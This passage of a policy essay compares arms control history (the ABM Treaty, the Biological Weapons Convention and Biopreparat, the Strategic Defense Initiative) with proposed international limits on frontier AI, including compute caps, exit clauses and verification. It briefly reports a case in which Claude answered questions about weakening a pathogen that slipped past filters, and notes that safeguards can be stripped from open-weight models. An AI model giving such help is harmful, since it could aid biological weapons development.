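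Russian strategists might accept the diagnosis. Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, discusses AI alongside hypersonic and cyber weapons, and argues that the collapse of arms control has made technology crucial to strategic stability. A government that thinks this way will tend to see a rival's breakthrough as a bid for unilateral advantage, which is the starting premise of Hendrycks and his co-authors. Russian strategists may be less likely to accept the remedy. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, with a weak AI industry, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing American models. That is an American guess about Russian behaviour, and Russian officials could easily quote it as evidence of hostility. But it does expose a gap in the theory, because Russia has no leading AI project to sabotage, and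 so the vulnerability between Washington and Moscow would not be mutual.

Public silence doesn't prove a lack of interest. At a 2025 seminar recorded in PIR Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025), the Russian expert Yulia Tseshkovskaya said that her country does debate AI regulation, but in a "more closed" way, among experts and companies.

### How a cap on AI would end

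Several authors also borrow the numerical ceiling from this period, proposing that governments limit the computing power anyone may use to train one AI model. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, asked in 2026 how such an agreement should end, and looked for precedents in earlier treaties on arms and the environment. Those he surveyed mostly set out how a party may withdraw, and none specifies when its purpose has been achieved and the limits can be lifted.

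| Agreement | Length | Notice before leaving | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | United States withdrew, 2002 |
| START I | 15 years, with 5-year extensions | 6 months | Expired 2009 |
| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Expired 2026, after Russia's suspension |
| AI cap recommended by Finke | 5 years, plus up to 2 | 4 months | Proposal only |

Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap by whether they reflect the real danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave to governments and whether they have worked before. A fixed date is easy to check, but it could arrive without AI having become safer, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. Agreement among experts that the risks are under control would be a more accurate test, but governments might not accept the experts'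 verdict. He therefore recommends a five-year cap during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the governments cannot agree on those conditions, they can extend the cap for two more years or let it end.

Finke bases the four months' notice on construction times. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to catch up and is starting to build. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members should be able to leave within that time. But his cap would probably let members keep running existing models, and a member with large data centres for doing so could switch them to a forbidden training run almost as soon as the notice expired. After Bush left the ABM Treaty, the United States took about two more years to install its first interceptors in Alaska, which gave Russia time to adjust, but a rival might not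 have that time after a withdrawal from an AI agreement.

American negotiators would probably insist on an exit clause of this kind. Their predecessors did so in 1972 over Soviet objections, and a president who needs 67 votes in the Senate has to satisfy senators like Jackson. A short fixed term would also suit anyone who wants the cap as a temporary advantage. Finke is wary of the clause, given how the ABM Treaty and the NPT turned out, and would leave it out if no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI.

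China has never signed a two-party treaty limiting its own weapons, so it has no record of leaving one. It has reason to want a longer notice period, because the United States has more computing power and would gain more from a sudden exit. But a long agreement could also keep China behind the United States, so China might want an early review and a right to equal ceilings. Some proposals address the risk of sudden exit by giving each member a digital key that can shut down the others' AI infrastructure. China would probably distrust that idea, since it already suspects that Nvidia's chips contain hidden controls. Wu's objection to inspectors at missile bases would apply less to large data centres, which cannot be hidden, although Chinese officials might still refuse to show foreigners what runs inside them.

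Russian negotiators would remember the American withdrawal in 2002 and ask for something harder to revoke, or for concessions in advance. They might link the cap to missile defence, as they tried to do in New START, and reserve the right to leave if American AI advanced too far. But Russia would first have to be included in the negotiations. Finke's example assumes that NATO members and China sign, which would leave Russia among the outsiders whose progress could end the agreement.

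## The Biological Weapons Convention and the fear of cheating

Unlike the United States, which gave six months' notice before leaving the ABM Treaty, the Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) while secretly running a huge programme that the convention forbade. American officials have been wary of unverified promises ever since.

The convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, or the means to deliver them as weapons. The ban depends on purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The amount a laboratory holds is weak evidence of its purpose, because germs multiply quickly. A bacterium that divides every half hour would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day if its food lasted.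 A government could destroy its stockpile before inspectors arrived and regrow it later from a vial.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused member may have a veto. Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* calls the complaint procedure ineffective.

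Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in the late 1960s, and its draft would have let the UN investigate alleged attacks. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit group, it suddenly gave way on 30 March 1971 and offered its own draft. The Soviet draft left out the investigations, and Britain and the United States accepted the omission. *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (2019) argues that the Soviet Union would not have considered on-site verification before 1986. American officials expected the Soviets to reject it, as Cross (2021) notes, and their own negotiator called the convention a "gentleman's agreement".

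The United States could accept the Biological Weapons Convention because it required other countries to give up weapons that Washington had already given up. Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons unilaterally in November 1969. His advisers thought they were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in war, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

### Biopreparat

Soviet leaders drew a different conclusion, and in about 1973 they approved a large expansion of their biological weapons programme. They set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency that also made real vaccines and drugs. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992, said it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. Estimates for the whole programme, including the army's institutes, go up to about 60,000. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about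 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at the site but could not prove it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon to give up biological weapons and was active in Pugwash, spoke to Soviet doctors in the 1980s and found the meat story plausible. In 1992 he and his colleagues were able to visit the city. They mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. They estimated that the escaped spores weighed no more than about a gram. Meetings between scientists may have helped produce the ABM Treaty, but they could not be relied on to expose the lies of a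 determined government.

The West learned the truth from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, and their experts visited several sites in January 1991. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the convention, and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. He agreed to let American and British experts see more sites, while Russian experts visited laboratories and drug company plants in the United States. These visits ended in the mid-1990s, before any Western expert had seen the main military laboratories. Russian officials have since backed away from Yeltsin's admission, and the State Department has said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme.

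The Soviet Union may have violated the convention partly because it feared that the United States was violating it too. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that the FBI encouraged this belief by feeding Soviet intelligence false reports of secret American work on germ weapons. If he is right, an American deception helped motivate the worst violation of the treaty, and Moscow had no inspectors who could have corrected its mistake.

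### The protocol of 2001

In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol to add verification. The final draft combined declarations of relevant sites, visits to them, and investigations when one member accused another. Its supporters wanted a government considering cheating to be less sure that it could hide, though they didn't expect inspectors to catch every violation.

On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that Washington was "unable to support the current text, even with changes", the Arms Control Association reported. According to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. According to the Acronym Institute's summary of their statement, European governments replied that they did not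 think the costs outweighed the benefits.

American resistance began before the presidency of George W. Bush, who usually gets the blame. In the 1990s the Los Angeles Times' *Biological Weapons Treaty Needs Teeth* complained that Bill Clinton was holding up the talks by refusing a type of inspection that most other members thought essential. Clinton's officials also said that the convention was not verifiable in the American sense of the word. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quoted this admission and raised a constitutional objection. It argued that a government can open its own missile bases to inspectors, but that the BWC also applies to private companies, which have rights to privacy and to their trade secrets.

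Both sides could cite events from that autumn. In September journalists revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether anyone would notice. Nobody did, which supports Mahley's doubts about detection. But a secret germ plant, even one built for defence, is also what another country would most want to inspect. Within weeks someone had posted anthrax spores to American senators and journalists, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

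### The readings against the record

American sceptics conclude that an unverified treaty binds only the honest, and the Soviet programme is strong evidence for this. But the United States lost little by complying, because it had given up its germ weapons before the treaty existed. The ban also gave London and Washington grounds to confront Gorbachev, and most of the convention's members have never faced a serious accusation of violating it. The sceptics' argument seems to call for more verification, yet in 2001 the American government preferred no verification to a weak version. That preference was defensible, because a weak inspection can clear a guilty country, but it would have been more convincing if Washington had proposed something stronger in the following two decades.

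Chinese Foreign Ministry spokespeople often say that the United States alone has blocked verification for more than 20 years. This is largely true of the 2001 decision, and *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel 2025) describes later American answers to the demand as tepid and ambiguous. But the United States was not the only obstacle. In the 1990s Chinese negotiators resisted some intrusive visits, and China joined other developing countries in pressing for looser export controls. The talks might well have failed over such demands even if Mahley had not objected. Beijing risks little by supporting inspections while it can count on Washington to refuse them, and its own record on openness is poor. In 2021 Chinese authorities declined to give a World Health Organization team the raw data on early Covid cases.

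After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia in turn accused the Pentagon of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The Pentagon had in fact supported 46 laboratories and health facilities there over nearly 20 years, but this work grew out of an American programme to secure Soviet pathogens and find peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists, in which Russia had taken part. Russia took its complaint to the Security Council, the first time any member of the convention had used that procedure. In November 2022 only China voted with Russia for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and ten members abstained. UN officials said that they knew of no such weapons programme. Fluegel calls the Russian campaign disinformation, and the evidence supports him. The charge is still hard to disprove, because a laboratory that studies dangerous germs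 to catch outbreaks early looks much like one that studies them to make weapons. An international inspectorate could at least have visited the laboratories, but the United States had earlier rejected one.

Moscow refused to let inspectors into its laboratories to protect a weapons programme, and Washington did the same to protect its biodefence work and drug companies. A peculiarly Russian culture of secrecy is therefore a weak explanation for Moscow's refusal, especially as Moscow accepted inspectors at its missile bases under the INF Treaty of 1987.

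### Where AI resembles biology

Much of AI has the features that make biology hard to police. The same model can help a student and a poisoner, private companies do most of the work, and anyone with a copy of a finished model can make more, just as anyone with a vial of bacteria can grow more. Training the most capable models is different, because it takes a very large installation and scarce equipment.

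| | Germ weapons | Training a frontier model | Using or adapting a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful equivalent | Vaccines, drugs, brewing | Nearly all commercial AI | Nearly all commercial AI |
| What an outsider might see | An ordinary laboratory or factory | Vast data centres and their power supply | Often nothing |
| Scarce supplies | Few | Advanced chips, most of them made by one Taiwanese company | Far fewer chips |
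| Who can do it | Governments, companies, small groups | A few companies and governments | Anyone with access or a copy |

The table includes brewing because, as the American analyst James Lewis recalls in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), early efforts to control germ weapons even considered restrictions on breweries, whose equipment can produce either beer or germs for weapons. Lewis also gives an example of what can go wrong when a government judges from a distance. In 1998 the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan because satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons.

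Unlike satellites, AI companies can read what their customers ask, but they still struggle to judge intent. In September 2026 Anthropic described its first documented cases of misuse of its models that could support the development of biological weapons. In one case, according to NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, its model Claude answered questions about weakening a pathogen. Anthropic's filters let the answers through because vaccine makers also weaken pathogens.

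AI agreements vary widely in how closely they resemble the BWC. A limit on very large training runs applies to buildings and chips that outsiders can find and count, even if checking what the chips are doing is harder. A promise not to use AI for a forbidden purpose fully shares the BWC's problem. Specialised models for designing proteins or genomes are also hard to monitor, because they are usually much smaller than general-purpose models and don't need a giant data centre.

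### An AI system to catch cheats

On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The promise was surprising because the United States had rejected the protocol. As *A very thin gruel, indeed* points out, Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on it, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. The piece appeared on The Trench, a blog by a specialist who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years.

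Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, gave more detail at an event in Geneva that December. He thought AI could help governments fill in the voluntary reports that members exchange, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification at the end, as something that might come later, and didn't connect it to AI. One person who attended an American briefing that month said the initiative would keep people busy for a couple of years but lacked a concrete vision.

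A simple calculation shows why AI is unlikely to replace inspectors. Suppose a system scans the publications and purchases of 10,000 laboratories, of which ten are secretly working on weapons. Suppose also that it is very good, so that it flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one in a hundred of the others:

flagged laboratories = 9 guilty + about 100 innocent

Eleven out of every twelve alarms are then false. The system still helps by cutting the list from 10,000 laboratories to about 109, but someone has to visit those laboratories, and states were already disagreeing about such visits in 2001.

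Russia called Trump's idea "brilliant", Fluegel reports. Yet in December Russian delegates blocked the agenda of the convention's annual meeting, which broke up after one day. Trump's proposal had no text, so praising it committed Russia to nothing. China seems not to have responded directly. It already wanted members to negotiate a binding protocol, which Trump wasn't offering. He had also introduced his idea by blaming the pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", which was unlikely to win China's support.

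Talks on strengthening the convention continue, though the American proposal has contributed little to them. After a session in August 2026, the working group had five days of negotiation left to finish its recommendations for a review conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Verification is one of the group's seven topics. Delegates made progress on a body to follow new science but still disagreed about transfers of materials and technology. Some wanted easier access for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse exports. Article X of the convention promises peaceful cooperation, much as Article IV of the NPT does, and the dispute over it resembles the one over AI chips. In October a Chinese arms control official at the UN again called for more cooperation on peaceful technology, according to China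 Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026).

### What an unchecked pledge is worth

The BWC has worked best for governments that did not much want germ weapons. A pledge without verification can be useful to them because it records a decision they have already made and exposes the few who break it to shame. Most governments have no wish to help terrorists make a plague, so a promise to stop AI companies from giving such help might hold fairly well even without verification, though careless companies would still be a problem.

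A promise not to build the most capable AI would be much weaker. Governments and companies want such systems for profit, prestige and military advantage, and, like Alibek's colleagues, each would suspect the others of continuing in secret. Exposure would also have to come faster. Pasechnik defected about 16 years after Soviet leaders approved the expansion, and a secret AI project could achieve its purpose in a small fraction of that time. Staff at commercial AI companies change jobs and talk to journalists, which helps bring secret work to light, but a military project in any of the three countries would be harder to expose.

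In an address to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked governments to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI*, 2026). The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids making these weapons by any method, so a ban that only repeated this would be a second unverified promise. The ban would add something if it obliged governments to make developers test their models for dangerous biological knowledge, secure them against theft and report misuse. Amodei also asked for ways to evaluate frontier models and verify commitments (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

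### Whether the fear travels

Fear of biological terrorism has been more widely shared than most of the concerns in this history. In 2004 the Security Council, including China, Russia and the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 warned that AI makes it easier for non-experts to design and obtain biological weapons. A third version with an updated list of risks appeared on 14 September 2026, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang 2026). The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for screening DNA orders and testing AI models' knowledge of biology.

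Russia's record is more mixed. In 2016 it proposed a convention against chemical and biological terrorism, but American officials doubted that it would fill any gap in existing law. At the Security Council meeting in September 2026, the Russian diplomat Alexander Repkin objected to discussing AI only in terms of risk. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, he warned that Western governments would use their influence on the Council to impose a self-interested approach. He wanted each topic handled in a specialised forum that included more developing countries. For biological weapons, that forum would presumably be the BWC, whose agenda Russia had blocked nine months earlier.

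None of the three governments seems to have taken up Amodei's ban that day. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation and for equal attention to development and security, and the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said rapid progress was no reason to pause. Lewis thinks calls for such an agreement are "disconnected from reality". He doubts that China and Russia want serious talks, and suspects Beijing might enter negotiations to slow the Americans down. His scepticism about a formal treaty looks justified so far. It applies less to national rules that happen to match, which the Chinese and American documents suggest are possible.

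The framing could still backfire if Americans combine it with talk of dominance. In NTI's article on the Trump-Xi summit, Nathan Paxton argues that if China is shut out of the most powerful AI, it might begin to suspect the United States of wanting biological weapons, whatever Washington says. Open models are a likely place for the framing to backfire. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and users can strip the safeguards from a published model. An American demand to stop publishing them might be good biosecurity policy, but Chinese officials could easily see it as one more attempt to hold their companies back.

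## The Strategic Defense Initiative and the Soviet collapse

Many Americans who distrust arms control believe that a weapons programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, did more than any treaty to end the Soviet threat. Ronald Reagan announced it on 23 March 1983 in his televised *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security*, after a long defence of his military budget. He asked American scientists to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He proposed research rather than deployment, warned that it might not succeed before the end of the century, and promised to stay within the ABM Treaty. He said that the United States sought no superiority, but admitted that defences combined with offensive missiles could look like "fostering an aggressive policy".

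The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. By the end of the century it had cost more than $60 billion without producing a working system, according to George Mason University's page on the speech.

In the popular account, as summarised by Pacific Forum, an American research institute, Washington knew that it had the stronger economy and pushed Moscow into a military competition that drained Soviet resources. Missile defence, "realistic or not", was the last straw. Reagan did not say that he meant to bankrupt the Soviet Union, and that claim came later. SDI did not have to work for this account to be true, so its technical failure neither supports nor refutes it. The claim depends on how Moscow responded and how much that response cost.

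### What Moscow planned and spent

The best evidence on the Soviet response comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, draws on them in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* Soviet leaders at once accused Reagan of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. This was the crisis argument against missile defence, which American physicists had taken to Pugwash 20 years earlier. But the commission that ran the Soviet defence industry held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with anything connected to Reagan's plan. Another commission, under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, thought anyone was unlikely to field even prototypes of laser or particle-beam weapons before about 2000.

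The defence industry was keener, because a large American programme was a good argument for a large Soviet one. In July 1985 the government approved two collections of projects that roughly imitated SDI. Two years later it approved two more, this time to defeat an American defence:

| Programme | Approved | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-20 | July 1985 | Missile defence from the ground, chiefly around Moscow | Moscow system began trial service in December 1989 |
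| SK-1000 | July 1985 | Missile defence from space, and anti-satellite weapons | No sign of work on its beam weapons after 1987 |
| Protivodeystviye ("Counteraction") | 1987 | Missiles able to get through a defence in space | Contingency plan, never carried out |
| Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R") | 1987 | Attacks on the defence's satellites | One system entered service in 1991 and left it in 1993 |

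The history of a laser weapon called Skif shows how quickly Soviet priorities changed. Engineers had worked on it since 1976 and still had no laser fit for use in space. After the 1985 decision, they had orders to launch something as early as 1986, even if only a mock-up. But when Mikhail Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he argued for limits on testing missile defences in space, which made a Soviet laser platform awkward. In February 1987, officials cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests. The spacecraft took off that May, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit, and by September its builders had stopped work on a successor.

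Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures. Engineers suggested shorter-burning engines, heat-absorbing coatings, and missiles that would rotate so that a laser could not keep heating one spot. They also studied a version of the SS-18 missile with eight separate second stages, which would give the defence eight targets instead of one early in the flight. Most of these measures used proven technology. By Soviet estimates, Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20 and less than 1 per cent as much as SK-1000.

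The second comparison exaggerates the Soviet effort, because industry officials had put nearly every Soviet space project into SK-1000, including the Mir space station and the Buran shuttle, probably to protect their funding. That habit also explains why the 1985 programmes look so large on paper. Most of their expensive parts existed before Reagan's speech, and most of the new ones never got beyond studies. Podvig therefore concludes that the response to SDI put no measurable strain on the Soviet economy. He warns that Soviet cost figures are unreliable and relies mainly on what the Soviet Union built and tested.

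In December 1987, at a summit in Washington, Gorbachev effectively dropped his demand for limits on SDI. Soviet officials had just approved a cheap way to defeat the system. It is hard to attribute the concession to bankruptcy, because officials rarely discussed moving money to the civilian economy until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions on SDI.

A weaker version of the claim, that American technology affected how Gorbachev saw his own country, could still be true. Kataev's papers can show what the defence industry planned, but they are a poorer guide to Gorbachev's thinking. He knew that military spending as a whole was a heavy burden. Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Soviet space research institute, later joked that the Americans had oversold SDI and the Russians had overbought it.

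### American and Russian explanations

In *Nuclear No-How* (2021), the American defence analyst Peter Huessy makes the "peace through strength" argument that the Soviet empire collapsed because the United States and its allies challenged Moscow instead of preserving the status quo. But the collapse came eight years after Reagan's speech. In those years, Gorbachev loosened the party's control, nationalist movements grew in the Soviet republics, and world oil prices roughly halved in 1986. Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic reforms in 1992, put much of the blame on falling oil revenue and the cost of importing grain.

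It is also unclear how many American officials thought they were bankrupting the Soviet Union. As late as 1986 Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, told an Australian visitor that the Soviet Union was about to overtake America in military power, according to The Strategist's *The China threat and lessons from the collapse of the Soviet Union* (2021). A few officials did plan to exploit Soviet weakness. The best known was Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and had argued since the 1970s for steering the competition towards areas where the United States had an advantage.

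Most Russian schoolchildren learn a version of history close to the American claim. *Specter of new arms race has Russia recalling Soviets' fate*, published by The Christian Science Monitor in 2019, reported that they are taught that a ruinous arms race helped to bankrupt their country. In February 2024 Vladimir Putin warned parliament that the West was trying to exhaust Russia in an arms race, as it had exhausted the Soviet Union in the 1980s. He said that Soviet military spending had then reached 13 per cent of GDP. Russia's military spending in 2024 was about 7 per cent of GDP, by the estimate of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), mostly because of its invasion of Ukraine.

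Other Russians call SDI a bluff, and there was some deception. Congressional auditors found in 1994 that the Pentagon had planned to set off an explosion in early tests if an interceptor passed close to its target, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. They found no evidence that this trick was used in the successful test of June 1984. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, also writes about disinformation in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, though he still thinks the programme played some part in ending the Cold War. If the deception was meant to fool Soviet scientists, it largely failed with Velikhov's commission.

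Retired Soviet officers often say that they understood SDI's limits early and that Gorbachev conceded too much anyway. The archives only partly support the first claim, since the government spent two years trying to imitate SDI before it settled on countermeasures. As for the concessions, Gorbachev had a fallback plan, so he looks less helpless than his Russian critics or American admirers suggest. Russian engineers kept some of the work on countermeasures. A gliding warhead that they first designed in the 1980s to evade SDI flew again in 2004, this time to counter newer American defences, and its descendant, Avangard, entered service in 2019.

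### The Chinese lesson

The Chinese Communist Party has studied the Soviet collapse intensively and does not see the arms race as the main cause. The German Marshall Fund's *China is Losing the New Cold War* reports that the party's think tanks put much of the blame on Gorbachev for being too soft, and concluded that a ruling party needs a strong economy. In a speech that leaked in 2013, Xi Jinping said that Soviet communists had lost their convictions and that nobody had been man enough to resist. The lesson is mostly about party discipline, and a leader can accept it without limiting how many missiles he builds.

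Military exhaustion is more prominent in academic work. Xu Ruojie of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Wang Siyu of Shanghai International Studies University call Marshall's approach a "strategic trap" in *竞争性战略对大国军事安全竞争的引导与塑造* ("How competitive strategy guides and shapes great-power military competition", 2024). In their account, the stronger country picks a field where it has a lasting advantage and where its rival feels too threatened to stay out. It exaggerates its lead, as they think Reagan did with SDI, to get the rival to copy it. Export controls then force the rival to make every component at home. Eventually the rival changes its policy or runs out of resources, in what they call a "competition black hole".

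Xu and Wang are inconsistent about the evidence. They first reject the Western story of victory because nobody has reliable figures for Soviet military spending, but then conclude that the United States dragged the Soviet Union down. They also write that Moscow began pouring resources into the race in 1983, two years before the first big decision in Kataev's papers. Many of their sources are American, including a triumphal book by Peter Schweizer that they admit critics find exaggerated. They complain that Chinese scholars translate too much and analyse too little, but they largely repeat the American claim that the arms race brought down the Soviet Union, using it to warn China rather than to praise American policy.

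Wu, who advises China to favour long negotiations, draws almost the opposite lesson from the same rivalry. Xu and Wang treat Reagan's talks with Gorbachev as "strategic reassurance", a way to keep the pressure from causing a war.

### "Into oblivion"

China heard the boast more directly in May 2020, when Marshall Billingslea, Donald Trump's new arms control envoy, spoke at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. He said that Americans knew how to win arms races and "how to spend the adversary into oblivion". But he added that "we sure would like to avoid it", and he wanted a three-way agreement to prevent a three-way race (Morrison, *Special Presidential Envoy Marshall Billingslea on the Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, 2020).

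The rest of Billingslea's remarks would not have reassured a Chinese reader much. He said he was less interested in what China wanted than in what it "needs to do". He did not expect the United States to accept any limits on missile defence. He offered Beijing the prestige of negotiating with the two largest nuclear powers.

That September, Tong Zhao explained in *View From Beijing* (Zhao 2020) why the threat could not work. He wrote that China's leaders were confident of outcompeting the United States in the long run, and that such talk confirmed their suspicion that arms control is something the strong impose on the weak. He advised Washington to tone down its rhetoric and offer to limit some of its own capabilities, particularly where it was ahead. He also suggested a joint study of whether the United States could build a missile defence that would stop North Korean missiles but leave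 China able to retaliate.

China did not join the talks. When Billingslea met Russian officials in Vienna in June 2020, he posted a photograph of empty seats with Chinese flags. A Chinese spokesman told the Americans to stop playing "boring tricks", according to Global Times' *FM slams US envoy's tweet, urges US to stop playing 'boring tricks'* (2020). Billingslea saw progress later that year, when a Chinese diplomat's allusion to possible negotiations sounded to him "a little bit like we're pre-negotiating", the Washington Examiner's *US believes China willing to talk about ‘dangerous’ nuclear arms buildup* (2020) reported. No negotiation followed while Trump was in office. The two governments did not hold official arms control talks until November 2023, under Joe Biden, and China suspended them the next year.

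It is hard to say whether the framing backfired, because China had refused before Billingslea spoke and kept refusing afterward. His remark probably made the refusal easier to defend.

The threat was also weaker than it had been in Reagan's day. Suppose that two countries spend the same amount on weapons. Then:

burden on the smaller economy = burden on the larger economy ÷ relative size

In the mid-1980s the United States spent about 6 per cent of its GDP on defence. The CIA thought the Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one, so matching American spending would have taken about 12 per cent of Soviet GDP. In 2024 the United States spent about 3.4 per cent of its GDP on defence, and China's economy was nearly two-thirds the size of the American one, so China could have matched American spending with a little over 5 per cent of its GDP. SIPRI estimates that China spent about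 1.7 per cent.

### The race in AI policy

Since 2025 American officials have called AI a race more insistently than Reagan ever called missile defence one. In January 2025 Trump signed an executive order that made it national policy to sustain American "dominance" in AI. In Paris the next month, Vice-President JD Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI by worrying about safety. In July the administration titled its AI plan "Winning the Race" and compared the contest to the space race. In December, when Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws on AI, he said the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy.

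The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is the clearest evidence that this language makes restraint harder. It tells the armed forces to treat military AI as a race in which speed wins, and to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems, the same case a Soviet planner could have made for Skif in 1985.

Chinese officials usually deny that they are racing. CSIS's *Can Cooperation on Missile Defense Avoid a U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Race?* (2020) noted that they denied being in a nuclear arms race and blamed American missile defences for China's build-up. On AI, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 that disorderly competition between countries was a "grey rhino" (a large danger in plain sight). But China's 2017 AI plan had already set the goal of leading the world by 2030, and Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China must rely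 on itself for AI, including high-end chips and basic software.

Xu and Wang include AI and chips among the fields where they think Washington is repeating the strategy it used against the Soviet Union. They argue that American controls are meant to make China pay for developing everything itself. Xi has asked the country to do exactly that, and his call for self-reliance doesn't fit well with the fear of a trap. Xu and Wang do not say how China could refuse to compete without falling behind, and perhaps it can't.

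Xu and Wang also distrust American talk of "guardrails", the Biden administration's word for measures to stop competition from turning into conflict. In their view, Washington plays up the danger of miscalculation so that international opinion will press China to accept American rules. This view is a more serious obstacle to an AI agreement than any boast about winning, because those who hold it will take American arguments for reducing risk as evidence of bad faith. But Xu and Wang are scholars, not officials, and their government did agree to an AI dialogue in 2026.

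The idea of an AI race caught on easily in Russia. Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In November 2025 he called for Russian-made language models as a matter of sovereignty and said that the country could not depend on foreign ones. He has warned against being drawn into a ruinous arms race, but he doesn't seem to apply that warning to AI. Russia is too far behind in AI to exhaust itself by keeping up.

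### Racing within one's means

China's behaviour suggests that its leaders learned from the Soviet Union to keep military spending affordable and the party in control, but not to refrain from building up arms. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads by mid-2024 and would have over 1,000 by 2030. That looks like racing, and the German Marshall Fund article argued in 2018 that China was becoming entrenched in an arms race it could not sustain. But military spending remains a small burden for an economy of China's size.

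AI spending follows a similar pattern. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in computing over three years. Amazon alone planned to spend about $100 billion that year, mostly on data centres. Chinese companies have relied more on efficient training and on models that anyone can download, partly because they cannot buy enough of the best chips. A country that spends less by following the leader is difficult to bankrupt. If copying a leading model stays much cheaper than building one, the race may cost the leader more than the follower. SDI would likewise have cost the United States more than the Soviet Union if the Americans had deployed satellites that cheap weapons could destroy.

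### Whether pressure brings a rival to the table

Defenders of the race framing argue that a rival negotiates only when it expects to lose. The Soviet Union did return to arms talks in 1985, and some American officials credited SDI. Podvig finds that Soviet positions had hardly changed since the walkout of 1983, and that the main concession came from Washington, which agreed to put space weapons on the agenda. Reykjavik is better evidence for the defenders. Gorbachev offered very deep cuts in missiles there and withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI, so the programme evidently mattered to him. But it delayed an agreement he already wanted, and he stopped insisting on limits once his engineers had given him an inexpensive way to counter it.

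The defenders can also say that Reagan refused to trade SDI away and still got his treaties. That worked because Gorbachev wanted cuts for his own reasons. A Chinese leader who expects to catch up has less reason to settle early. Pressure might still help if Washington said what it would accept in return for easing it. But Billingslea ruled out the concession on missile defence that China cared about most, and the 2025 American AI plan makes dominance the goal, which leaves a rival little to gain by stopping.

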